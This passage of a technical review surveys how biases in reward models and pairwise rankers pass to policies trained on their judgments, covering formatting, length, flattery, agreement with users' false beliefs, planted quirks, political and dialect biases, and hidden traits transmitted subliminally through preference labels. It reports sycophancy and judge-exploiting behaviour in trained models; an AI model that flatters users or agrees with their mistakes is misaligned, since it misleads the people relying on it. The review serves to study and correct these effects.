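**Formatting.** Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same recipe as Snorkel, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, about 59,000 prompts in a single round and β = 0.1. They ran it with four judges: one trained without formatted answers, one given extra pairs favouring bold text, one given pairs favouring lists, and one given both.

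All four policies used more bold text and more lists than before training. The judge with extra bold pairs produced a stronger bias towards bold text than the unaltered judge did. But training on the unaltered judge also increased both formats, although that judge had shown almost no preference for lists in matched pairs. Removing a format from the judge's training data therefore didn't keep it from becoming more common in the policy's answers, possibly because the model's formatted answers were also its better ones.

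**Length and flattery.** *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it changed a judge's biases without retraining the rest of the judge. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter pointwise reward model based on Mistral. On pairs where style favored the answer people rejected, it scored people's choice higher only 20.3% of the time. Editing its final layer raised this to 56.1%. The researchers then trained two policies with GRPO, one with each version of the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to grade the policies' answers.

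| Policy | Judge used in training | Quality, 1 to 10 | Unneeded length | Flattery | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

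Training with the original judge made Qwen's answers 21% longer with almost no gain in quality, while training with the edited judge made them only 4% longer. Since only the judge changed, its bias probably caused most of the extra length. The flattery scores moved in the same direction, but the differences are small and come from one run per combination. Both policies are smaller than the judge, unlike in the PairRM runs.

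**Agreement with false beliefs.** In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on prompts in which the user holds a mistaken belief. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts.

This measurement predicted the effect of best-of-n sampling. Choosing from more samples made agreement more common on prompts where the judge favoured it and less common on the others. After PPO training, the policy also agreed with users' mistakes more often than before. That comparison covers all the prompts together, so it doesn't show that the prompts with a biased judge caused the increase.

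### Measuring a planted preference at both ends

The runs above show that style biases reach the trained model, but not how much of their strength is lost. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) measured the same planted preference in both the judge and the policy in *Behavioral Canaries*. They wanted to detect whether a company had trained on users' documents without permission. They put a marker in some documents and arranged the feedback to favor answers with an odd pattern when the marker was present. The pattern was a string of emojis, repeated punctuation or a random run of capital letters, and 1% of the training data carried it.

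The judge's bias was measured as its score for an answer with the pattern when the marker was present, minus its score for the same answer when the marker was absent. For the policy, the measure was how much the marker raised the log-probability of the pattern.

| Task | Bias in the judge (reward points) | Shift in the policy (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | 0.48 | 0.08 | 17% |
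| Meeting summaries | 0.53 | 0.12 | 23% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy reflects 17% to 23% of the judge's bias. These figures divide the policy's bias, measured in nats, by the judge's bias, measured in reward points, so they are not strictly shares. Doubling both the judge's scores and β would halve the ratio without changing the optimal policy.

Dividing the bonus by β gives a comparison in the same units. The KL coefficients were 0.01 for PPO and 0.04 for GRPO. At the optimum, a bonus of 0.48 could therefore raise the log-probability by up to 48 nats with PPO or 12 nats with GRPO, less if the pattern became nearly certain first. The measured 0.08 nats is less than 1% of either figure and makes the pattern only about 8% more likely. (This comparison is not in the paper, and it treats the KL coefficient as the β of the formula.)

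The policies barely learned the preference for random strings of capitals. They made only one pass through the data, and a model hardly ever writes such a string on its own. Chen and colleagues had to add an instruction to the prompt to make the pattern appear in enough samples for training to reward it. The choice between PPO and GRPO made no clear difference.

### Quirks that come with better answers

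In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) produced the opposite result, in which a quirk took over completely although the judge disfavored it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give good and poor answers about equally often on prompts containing "can you". Only the good answers mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant.

GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt by how helpful and harmless they were. In a separate test on pairs with similar content, it preferred the version without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But among the policy's own answers, the ones with "AI" were better. Only the winner mentioned "AI" in 41.2% of the training pairs, and only the loser did in 0.1%. Human raters showed the same pattern, with corresponding figures of 36.1% and 1.3%.

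DPO on these pairs raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%. PPO, using a reward model trained on the same pairs, had the same effect. The DPO run has the same structure as one round of Snorkel's loop, except that it uses GPT-4.1 instead of PairRM. A ranker can therefore show no preference for a quirk in any matched-pair test and still cause a model trained on its judgments to adopt that quirk.

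The reward model in the PPO run acquired the bias, preferring the version with "AI" in 76.9% of matched pairs. To test whether this was the only cause, Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that preferred answers without "AI". Best-of-n sampling with these models still selected more answers that mentioned "AI". They did not train policies with these models.

A small change to the formula explains the result. Suppose that, in the policy's own samples, answers with the feature are also better by q points on the judge's scale. Then:

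odds after training = odds before × exp((b + q) / β)

When b = −0.3 and q = 1, the judge dislikes the quirk, but the exponent is still positive, so the quirk spreads. A label records only which answer won, so a preference for quality looks the same in the data as a preference for the quirk.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the quirk to quality, and they leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training. Weaker links seem likely there. For example, if a model writes its most careful answers as formatted lists, training it on rankings based only on content will still make it write more lists.

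### What decides how much arrives

**How often the feature varies.** As with correct and incorrect answers, training can reinforce a feature only on prompts where some sampled answers have it and others don't. Shapira and colleagues express this as a covariance. When the KL penalty is strong, the change in a yes-or-no feature's share is approximately:

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (average score with the feature − average score without it) / β

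Here p is the share before training. With a gap of 0.5 and β = 1, a feature at 50% gains about 12 percentage points and a feature at 1% gains half a point. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy that almost never agrees with false beliefs is largely safe from this effect. That holds only while the KL penalty is strong, since in the earlier table a feature rises from 1% to 60% when β is 0.1.

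In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, a judge's bias toward answers with "AI" had a much larger effect when those were also the policy's better answers. When they made the answers with "AI" only slightly better than the others, choosing the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share did not rise. They also trained judges on the biased pairs and used them with PPO on ordinary models in which "AI" had no link to quality. The share rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other.

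A stronger preference in the judge generally produces a larger change in the policy. In the canary experiment, the effect grew with the share of training data that was biased and was close to zero when that share was 0.1%. Among the patterns tested, capital letters produced the largest shift and punctuation the smallest.

Zhang and colleagues compared one DPO run on 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, resetting the reference model every round. The judge's training data included extra pairs favouring bold text and lists. The policy's bias was already about as strong after the first round as after the single large run, and the next two rounds made it much stronger. PPO, which samples new answers throughout training, also produced more bias than the single DPO run.

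More data therefore added little once the policy had learned the preference, but training on fresh answers from the changed policy shifted it further. The reference was reset at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

In a PairRM loop, length meets all four conditions for a style preference to reach the trained model: the five sampled answers almost always differ in length, longer answers are sometimes better, PairRM favours them, and the published runs lasted three rounds. This may be why Wu and colleagues' models all came to write longer answers. A preference for emojis or random strings would be less likely to reach the model, because Mistral rarely writes them.

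### Remedies and what they cost

A length penalty, the simplest remedy, subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each extra word. It is easy to apply to any ranker, but it also penalises answers that need the space, and its size is hard to set. If a developer estimates it from all prompts together, the estimate may reflect that some questions need longer answers, which is irrelevant to a ranker that only compares answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues found that a correction fitted across prompts was worse than their own method at removing the link between length and score within each prompt.

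*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that a length-normalised loss, such as SimPO's, reduced the length problem in DPO but left other shortcuts. On school maths, bold text and hash marks alone were enough to separate the preferred model's answers from the rejected model's, and training became unstable. A developer can check a ranker's labels for similar shortcuts by testing whether a simple classifier can predict the winners from length and formatting. If it can, the policy can learn those features instead of quality.

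Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. If agreement simply adds a bonus b to the score, the penalty is b. It applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer needs prompts with known mistakes and a reliable way to detect agreement. They prove that the penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they do not test it in training.

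Bharadwaj and colleagues added the unwanted feature to rejected answers and fine-tuned the reward models on these counterfactual pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), but only 3.4 points for length. RewardBench scores barely changed. However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not been favouring those features more than people did. A developer should first measure which biases the ranker has and correct only those.

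**Removing or reweighting data.** Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text or lists, which removed 57% of their training data. The bias disappeared, but accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They got better results by training a judge with two outputs, one for quality and one that captures the effect of formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Chat accuracy fell by about one point, and reasoning accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.7%.

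In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) kept all the training pairs but weighted each one based on its measured effect on the judge's behaviour. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard level rose by 14.2 points, and overall accuracy held steady. Accuracy fell on one group of safety questions, which they traced to a small class of training pairs. The pair weights calculated for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma judge also worked for the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

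Fein and colleagues tried to remove length bias from judges that had already been trained. They took the average difference between a judge's internal activations on long and short answers as the direction for length, and removed that direction before the judge produced its score. In the OpenAssistant judge, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five judges fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for flattery because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

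*SteerRM* (2026) removes a judge's internal features linked to Markdown formatting. This raises accuracy when the wrong answer has the richer style but lowers it when the better answer does. The loss grows when a developer takes features found in one judge and removes them from another.

Liu and colleagues' edit adjusts only the last step, in which the judge turns its internal representation into a score. Their software estimates, without labels, which features most affect the scores on a new set of answers, and reduces the judge's reliance on at most a few of them. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard level rose by an average of 8.3 points across five judges, compared with 2.0 for fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs. The edit also has the best evidence from policy training. For both policies in the earlier table, training with the edited judge produced answers about as good as, or better than, training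 with the original judge.

None of these methods solves the problem of a quirk that correlates with quality. Hahm and colleagues tried three kinds of reward model designed to resist such shortcuts. The table shows the highest values each reached during PPO training. The win rate is measured against the policy before training, so 50% means no improvement.

| Reward model | How it works | Answers mentioning "AI" (%) | Win rate (%) |
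|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 100 | over 90 |
| RRM | Adds training pairs meant to expose irrelevant features | 67 | 70 |
| InfoRM | Limits how much information the judge keeps about an answer | 59 | 64 |

The two reward models that limited the quirk also lost much of the improvement in quality. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers made the quirk spread much less by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

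Changing the policy's samples may work better than changing the judge. If a developer rewrites some good answers without the quirk and some poor ones with it, the labels can separate the quirk from quality. This follows from the formula, because the rewriting brings q close to zero, but Hahm and colleagues did not test it. It also requires the developer to know what the quirk is.

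## Which values and hidden traits reach the trained model

Some of a ranker's preferences concern values, such as when to refuse a request, which side of an argument to support, or whose way of speaking sounds right. A ranker learns some of these from the choices in its training data and inherits others from the language model it started as. A judge can also have a hidden trait that affects its scores but that a reader can't detect in the answers. Researchers have documented learned values, inherited values and hidden traits in judges, but they have rarely tested whether a value reaches the trained policy.

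### Values from the preference data

PairRM's tendency to rank answers above refusals probably comes from its training data, and it has other tendencies that its accuracy scores don't show. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, including PairRM, for stereotypes and political opinions. In one test, StereoSet, the model chooses among three continuations of a sentence about a person. After a sentence that introduces an Arab man, one continuation describes him as a pacifist, another as a terrorist, and the third is about a dog.

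PairRM tended to choose the stereotype, and did so consistently for racial groups. A reward model on DeBERTa-v3-base, a smaller version of PairRM's encoder, showed no clear preference among the stereotype, its opposite and the irrelevant option. A useful judge should at least reject the irrelevant option, so this result isn't evidence of fairness. When Elle added descriptions of people from various demographic groups to the prompts, PairRM chose the stereotype significantly more often than its opposite in 92% of the tests. The method needs one score per option, but PairRM compares pairs, so PairRM's results depend on how Elle converted comparisons into scores.

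Elle then compared the models' scores with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. The models differed in how closely they matched the public as a whole, but the order of demographic groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched the opinions of people in the American South with less formal education.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared reward models' scores for left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, and every open model tested favoured the left-leaning ones. The researchers also trained new reward models on truthfulness data, after removing the explicitly political items they found. These models leaned left in 11 of 12 cases, and the larger ones usually leaned further left.

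The two results don't have to conflict, because they come from different tests. One compares scores for opposed statements, and the other compares how a model spreads its scores over survey options with how people spread their answers. Neither test shows what a particular ranker will favour on a particular issue.

**Dialect** affects how well a judge works for different users. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rule-based software to rewrite 1,843 non-code RewardBench pairs in African American Language. All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the rewritten pairs, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

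Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%. In 100 pairs, right labels would therefore outnumber wrong ones by 48 instead of 56, which would make the training signal on such prompts about a seventh weaker. Some of the new errors concerned safety. For a question in mainstream English about the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one model correctly ranked the refusal above the answer that gave a PIN, but it reversed that ranking for the AAL version, which left out the verb "is".

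The 17 models also scored mainstream versions of the answers higher than AAL versions, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03. Clumsy rewriting may explain part of this gap, since AAL speakers had rated the output of one of the two rewriting tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, only six of the 17 favoured the mainstream version, but that test had no prompts, so it isn't a clean comparison either.

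*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) changed only the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small and changed direction between tasks. On average, mainstream English prompts scored higher on algorithm problems, and African American Language (AAL) prompts scored higher on logic and planning. This bias should matter little in a PairRM loop because the ranker compares answers to the same prompt. Anything the prompt adds to both scores cancels out, but lower accuracy on AAL prompts does not.

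### How far preference training moves a policy's values

The most direct evidence on trained policies comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). The researchers selected 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset. They rephrased the prompts that weren't questions, then had models answer each question five times. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

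Supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers, quickly and substantially changed the values the model expressed. One Llama model gave far more neutral answers about immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, made its answers more supportive of immigration.

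Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with UltraFeedback, one of PairRM's training sets. DPO and SimPO trained the model directly on the preference labels. PPO used a reward model trained on those labels, so it is the closest of the three to training with a ranker. The table shows how the shares of supportive and neutral answers changed, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO, supportive | PPO, neutral | DPO, supportive | DPO, neutral | SimPO, supportive | SimPO, neutral |
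|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | −5 | +7 | −13 | +11 | −10 |
| Immigration | +11 | −10 | +2 | −12 | +18 | −17 |
| Climate change | +20 | −18 | +1 | −10 | +27 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, but a shift of 27 points seems too large for that description. Neutral answers became less common in all nine combinations, possibly because the preference data favours answers that take a position over balanced ones, much as reward models give higher scores to answers without hedges.

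They attribute the limited movement to UltraFeedback, where the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style, so the labels contain little information about values. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the labels always favoured the supportive answer, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. When the labels favoured opposition, which the starting model rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, probably because its KL penalty kept the model close to the starting policy.

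In Snorkel's loop, the five answers to a prompt will often take the same stance, so a ranker with strong political leanings could seldom pass them on to the policy. This is an inference, because none of the PairRM runs measured the policy's stance before and after training. Chen and colleagues traced a planted preference from judge to policy, but it was for odd text patterns, so their result doesn't show whether political leanings would transfer.

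### Values inherited from the base model

Two judges trained on identical preference data can still have different values because they started as different language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each built on either Llama or Gemma. One was ArmoRM, whose judgments produced better chat policies than PairRM's did.

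Each reward model scored a fixed list of words as possible answers to 54 versions of a simple question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Psychologists had already sorted the words into two groups: agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "friends").

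For the best thing, the Llama judges ranked agency words higher than the Gemma judges did, and the Gemma judges ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the values were normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

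The reversal is important because a judge could rank certain words high whatever the question. That may explain some of the results from a second word list, based on moral concerns. Llama judges ranked words about authority higher than Gemma judges did, both as the best thing and as the worst thing. Only words about care showed a clear reversal, with Gemma judges ranking them higher than Llama judges did as the best thing and lower as the worst.

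**Tracing the difference.** Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to the words as answers, even before any instruction training. To find the words on which the two models differ most, they used this formula:

score of a word = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If Gemma gives "Freedom" 5% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is about 0.47. Without the first factor, meaningless tokens would dominate the list. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger log ratio than "Freedom" in this example, but neither model is likely to write it. Across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" always scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

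The researchers also trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 pairs or more to remove most of the gap.

That figure doesn't apply to every judge. A judge built on Qwen2.5 leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and it still differed from the other two after training on about 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models from another developer still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

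PairRM was trained on six datasets, and one of them, Anthropic's chat comparisons, contains about 170,000 pairs. With that much training, PairRM may have lost much of what it inherited from its base model, DeBERTa. But nobody has measured PairRM's inherited values, and DeBERTa is an encoder that learned from text in a different way than Llama or Gemma.

Scoring single-word answers lets researchers check every candidate without sampling, and it reveals differences that accuracy benchmarks miss. These differences may not carry over to full answers, however. In Elle's dialect study, reward models scored single words found only in dialect texts higher than words found only in mainstream texts, but their preferences on whole reasoning problems depended on the task. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which answers of up to nine tokens showed the same general pattern as single words,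 but nine tokens is still far shorter than a chat reply.

They also write that the biases affect language models trained on these rewards, but they did not train any policies. A Llama-based judge could rank "freedom" above "love" and still have almost no effect on a policy if the policy's five answers are about tax law and mention neither. They cite a parallel study by Murthy and colleagues, which found that a policy's own base model keeps influencing its values throughout preference training. In a PairRM loop, the values Mistral started with may therefore matter more than those of its judge.

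### Traits with no visible trace

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to favour the same animal, although the lists contained no words. A pairwise ranker produces no text, so any hidden trait would have to reach the trained model through the ranker's choices.

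Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with a procedure much like Snorkel's. An ordinary Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy acted as the judge and measured how likely each list was under two instructions, to love an animal or to be a helpful assistant. The list whose likelihood rose most under the animal instruction became the preferred answer, and the list whose likelihood rose least became the rejected one. The researchers then trained the first model with DPO, once with these labels and once with them reversed.

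Afterwards, both trained models chose a favourite from five animals in 50 versions of a multiple-choice question. The first two columns of figures show the change in the model's preference for the judge's animal, compared with a control model.

| Judge's animal | Normal labels | Reversed labels | Questions on which normal labels gave the higher preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 82 |
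| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 96 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 52 |

The effect was clear for cats and lions and nearly absent for pandas. The reversed labels are a good control because both models trained on the same lists and differed only in the order of preference.

The judge's choices can carry up to 4.3 bits per prompt, because it picked a best and a worst from five lists and there are 20 ways to do that. The paper describes the labels as carrying one bit per comparison, which is true only of the order within a pair. The effect strengthened over repeated rounds, as the abstract reports, when the model imitated the preferred lists. With DPO, the total effect shrank in the second round for all three animals.

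In this experiment, the researchers isolated the trait by subtracting the judge's neutral score, which gave the judge an unusual advantage. In a more realistic version, the judge read two lists and named the one that better matched its "inner preferences". With the same instructed judge, normal labels beat reversed ones on only 0%, 12% and 34% of questions about cats, lions and pandas, so the effect ran in the wrong direction. With a judge that was fine-tuned to have the preference and also given the instruction, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%. This two-list version, the closest to a pairwise ranker, didn't transmit the trait reliably.

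### Hidden traits in reinforcement learning

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had two student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, instructed or fine-tuned to favour one animal. GRPO rewarded each list according to its log-likelihood under the judge, with nothing subtracted.

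Each run had a matching run with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favoured a different animal. Comparing the two removes most of the change that any judge would cause, such as learning the list format. This matters because the favoured animal accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judge's total effect on the student.

Kim and Choi's design had 48 settings, combining two students, two ways of giving the judge its trait, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings because the students wrote too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, which is meant to limit false positives to about 5% of the reported successes. The other 29 may have had effects too small to detect.

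The effect was small even where Kim and Choi established it. Their measure, S, is half the difference between the twins' changes in the log-odds of naming one animal over the other. At S = 0.035, the odds differ by a factor of exp(0.07), or about 1.07. If one twin were evenly split between elephants and tigers, the other would favour elephants by about 51.7% to 48.3%. The largest established effect corresponds to a factor of about 1.18. In free answers, the animal the students named changed in only two of the 12 settings Kim and Choi sampled, and chance could explain both.

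**The four stages.** Kim and Choi explain when transfer happens with an approximation for a single training step:

change in preference ≈ step size × sum over lists of (difference between the judges × pull of the list)

The "difference between the judges" is half the gap between the advantages they give a list. The "pull" is how closely making that list more likely goes along with favouring the first animal. If the elephant judge gives a list an advantage of 1.02 and the tiger judge gives it 0.98, the difference is 0.02. With the elephant judge, this difference moves the student slightly towards whichever animal the list pulls towards, even if that animal is the tiger.

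A trait has to pass through four stages, and it can fail at any of them:

1. **Emission:** The animal changes the judge's scores by more than rewording the instruction or repeating the fine-tuning would. This happened in 45 of the 46 settings. The judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, or numbers of a certain size.
2. **Absorption:** The lists that gain from this difference are ones whose pull is towards the judge's animal.
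3. **Transfer:** The small pushes add up over 80 training steps, although the student's lists keep changing.
4. **Behaviour:** The shift reaches the words the student would use in an answer, and not only the probability of a name in a fixed test sentence.

To test the cause, Kim and Choi split the reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which the judges differed. When they removed only the second part, in two settings, the students changed as much as before but the transfer disappeared. Replacing the scores with ranks in another test made no detectable difference, so a judge that only puts answers in order could also transmit a trait.

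It is less clear that the trait was a preference. Transfer occurred in five of six settings when Kim and Choi told the judge to love the animal, and still occurred in three when they told it to hate the animal. Much of the effect seems to come from the animal's name being in the instruction.

**Rude and harsh judges.** Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that valued being rude, harsh or persuasive, each paired with a judge that valued the opposite or a neutral manner. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. At the last step, they established transfer in six of 12 settings, four in the judge's direction and two against it. In one of those two, a judge that valued rudeness moved Qwen towards politeness.

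The effect was strongest in a Qwen student that wrote invented words for a judge that valued harshness and then became more likely to describe itself as harsh. Across the 12 settings, the choices implied by the students' answer probabilities moved with the judge by at most one percentage point. An undesirable trait can therefore pass through scores on meaningless text, but a change this small would be hard to notice in a chat model.

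### When the judge is another model

The most important result for PairRM is that Kim and Choi did not establish transfer in any setting where they changed the judge. They tested 46 settings in which Llama judged Qwen's lists or Qwen judged Llama's, and 16 combinations with 8-billion-parameter judges, some from the student's own family.

The new judges' scores still reflected the favoured animal, but the judges preferred different lists from the student's own model. The animal's effect on their scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with its effect on that model's scores. After getting through the first stage, the trait mostly failed at the second.

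PairRM and Mistral differ in architecture, vocabulary and size, so on this evidence a hidden trait in PairRM is unlikely to reach Mistral through subtle patterns in PairRM's rankings. The same probably holds for most small rankers, because a judge that is much smaller than the policy can't be a copy of it. Even a small Qwen ranker training a larger Qwen policy would resemble the 8-billion-parameter tests more than the successful ones. Sharing a base model may help a judge train a better policy, and these results suggest that it need not let hidden traits pass from judge to policy unless the two are nearly the same model.

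This inference is limited because nearly all the judges in both studies were language models that scored text by its log-likelihood. PairRM instead learned from preference data how to compare responses, and no study appears to have tested a trained compact ranker for this effect. Kim and Choi's student models were also small, were trained for only 80 steps, and wrote short lists. Ordinary answers contain far more that can affect a judge's choice, including visible features that can pass a preference from one model to any other.

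In one control, which is somewhat closer to a trained ranker, Kim and Choi fine-tuned judges on comparisons that always named both animals in the same words, so that only the preference differed. These judges learned the preference, but it affected their scores on the students' lists much less. The earlier positive transfer did not recur in the three settings that Kim and Choi highlight.

### Checking the values of a ranker and its policy

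A developer can start by running two or three rankers with different base models on the same sample of the policy's answers. People can then read the pairs from value-laden prompts on which the rankers choose different winners, and decide which choice they want. Christian and colleagues' experiments support this check, since changing only the base model changed a judge's values. Agreement between the rankers is weaker evidence, because comparing them can miss a bias they share. The seven reward models in Elle's opinion study came from several developers and base models, yet they tended to favour the same groups.

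Developers should also test the policy itself before and after training. They can use Bhatia and colleagues' method of asking open questions, sampling several answers and classifying their stance. Bhatia and colleagues used 50 questions per topic, which gives a standard error of up to 7 percentage points for the share of answers taking each stance. A developer who cares about a single topic should use several hundred questions on it. Multiple-choice questions are less reliable. Kim and Choi found that the measured effect often reversed when they swapped the order of the options.

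Something other than the ranker may have caused a change between the two tests. In Kim and Choi's runs, the movement that both judges produced varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the part due to the trait. To isolate the ranker's effect, a developer can train a second policy from the same starting point with a different ranker and compare the results. If both policies become equally less neutral, the cause is more likely to be the prompts, the training method, or a bias that the rankers share.

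A ranker that learned general helpfulness shouldn't be the only judge of dangerous requests. Adding instructions to its input is unlikely to fix this, since Elle's added descriptions changed the reward models' opinions only slightly and didn't reliably reduce stereotyping. It would be better to send those prompts to a separate judge that is accurate on refusals, and to pair a refusal with a harmful answer in each training example. This contrast probably matters, because Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO moved the model's stance much further when the two answers in each pair clearly disagreed.

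No PairRM run included a separate safety judge, so its benefit there is untested. The safety judge also needs testing on prompts in several dialects, because of failures like the one with the iPhone PIN.
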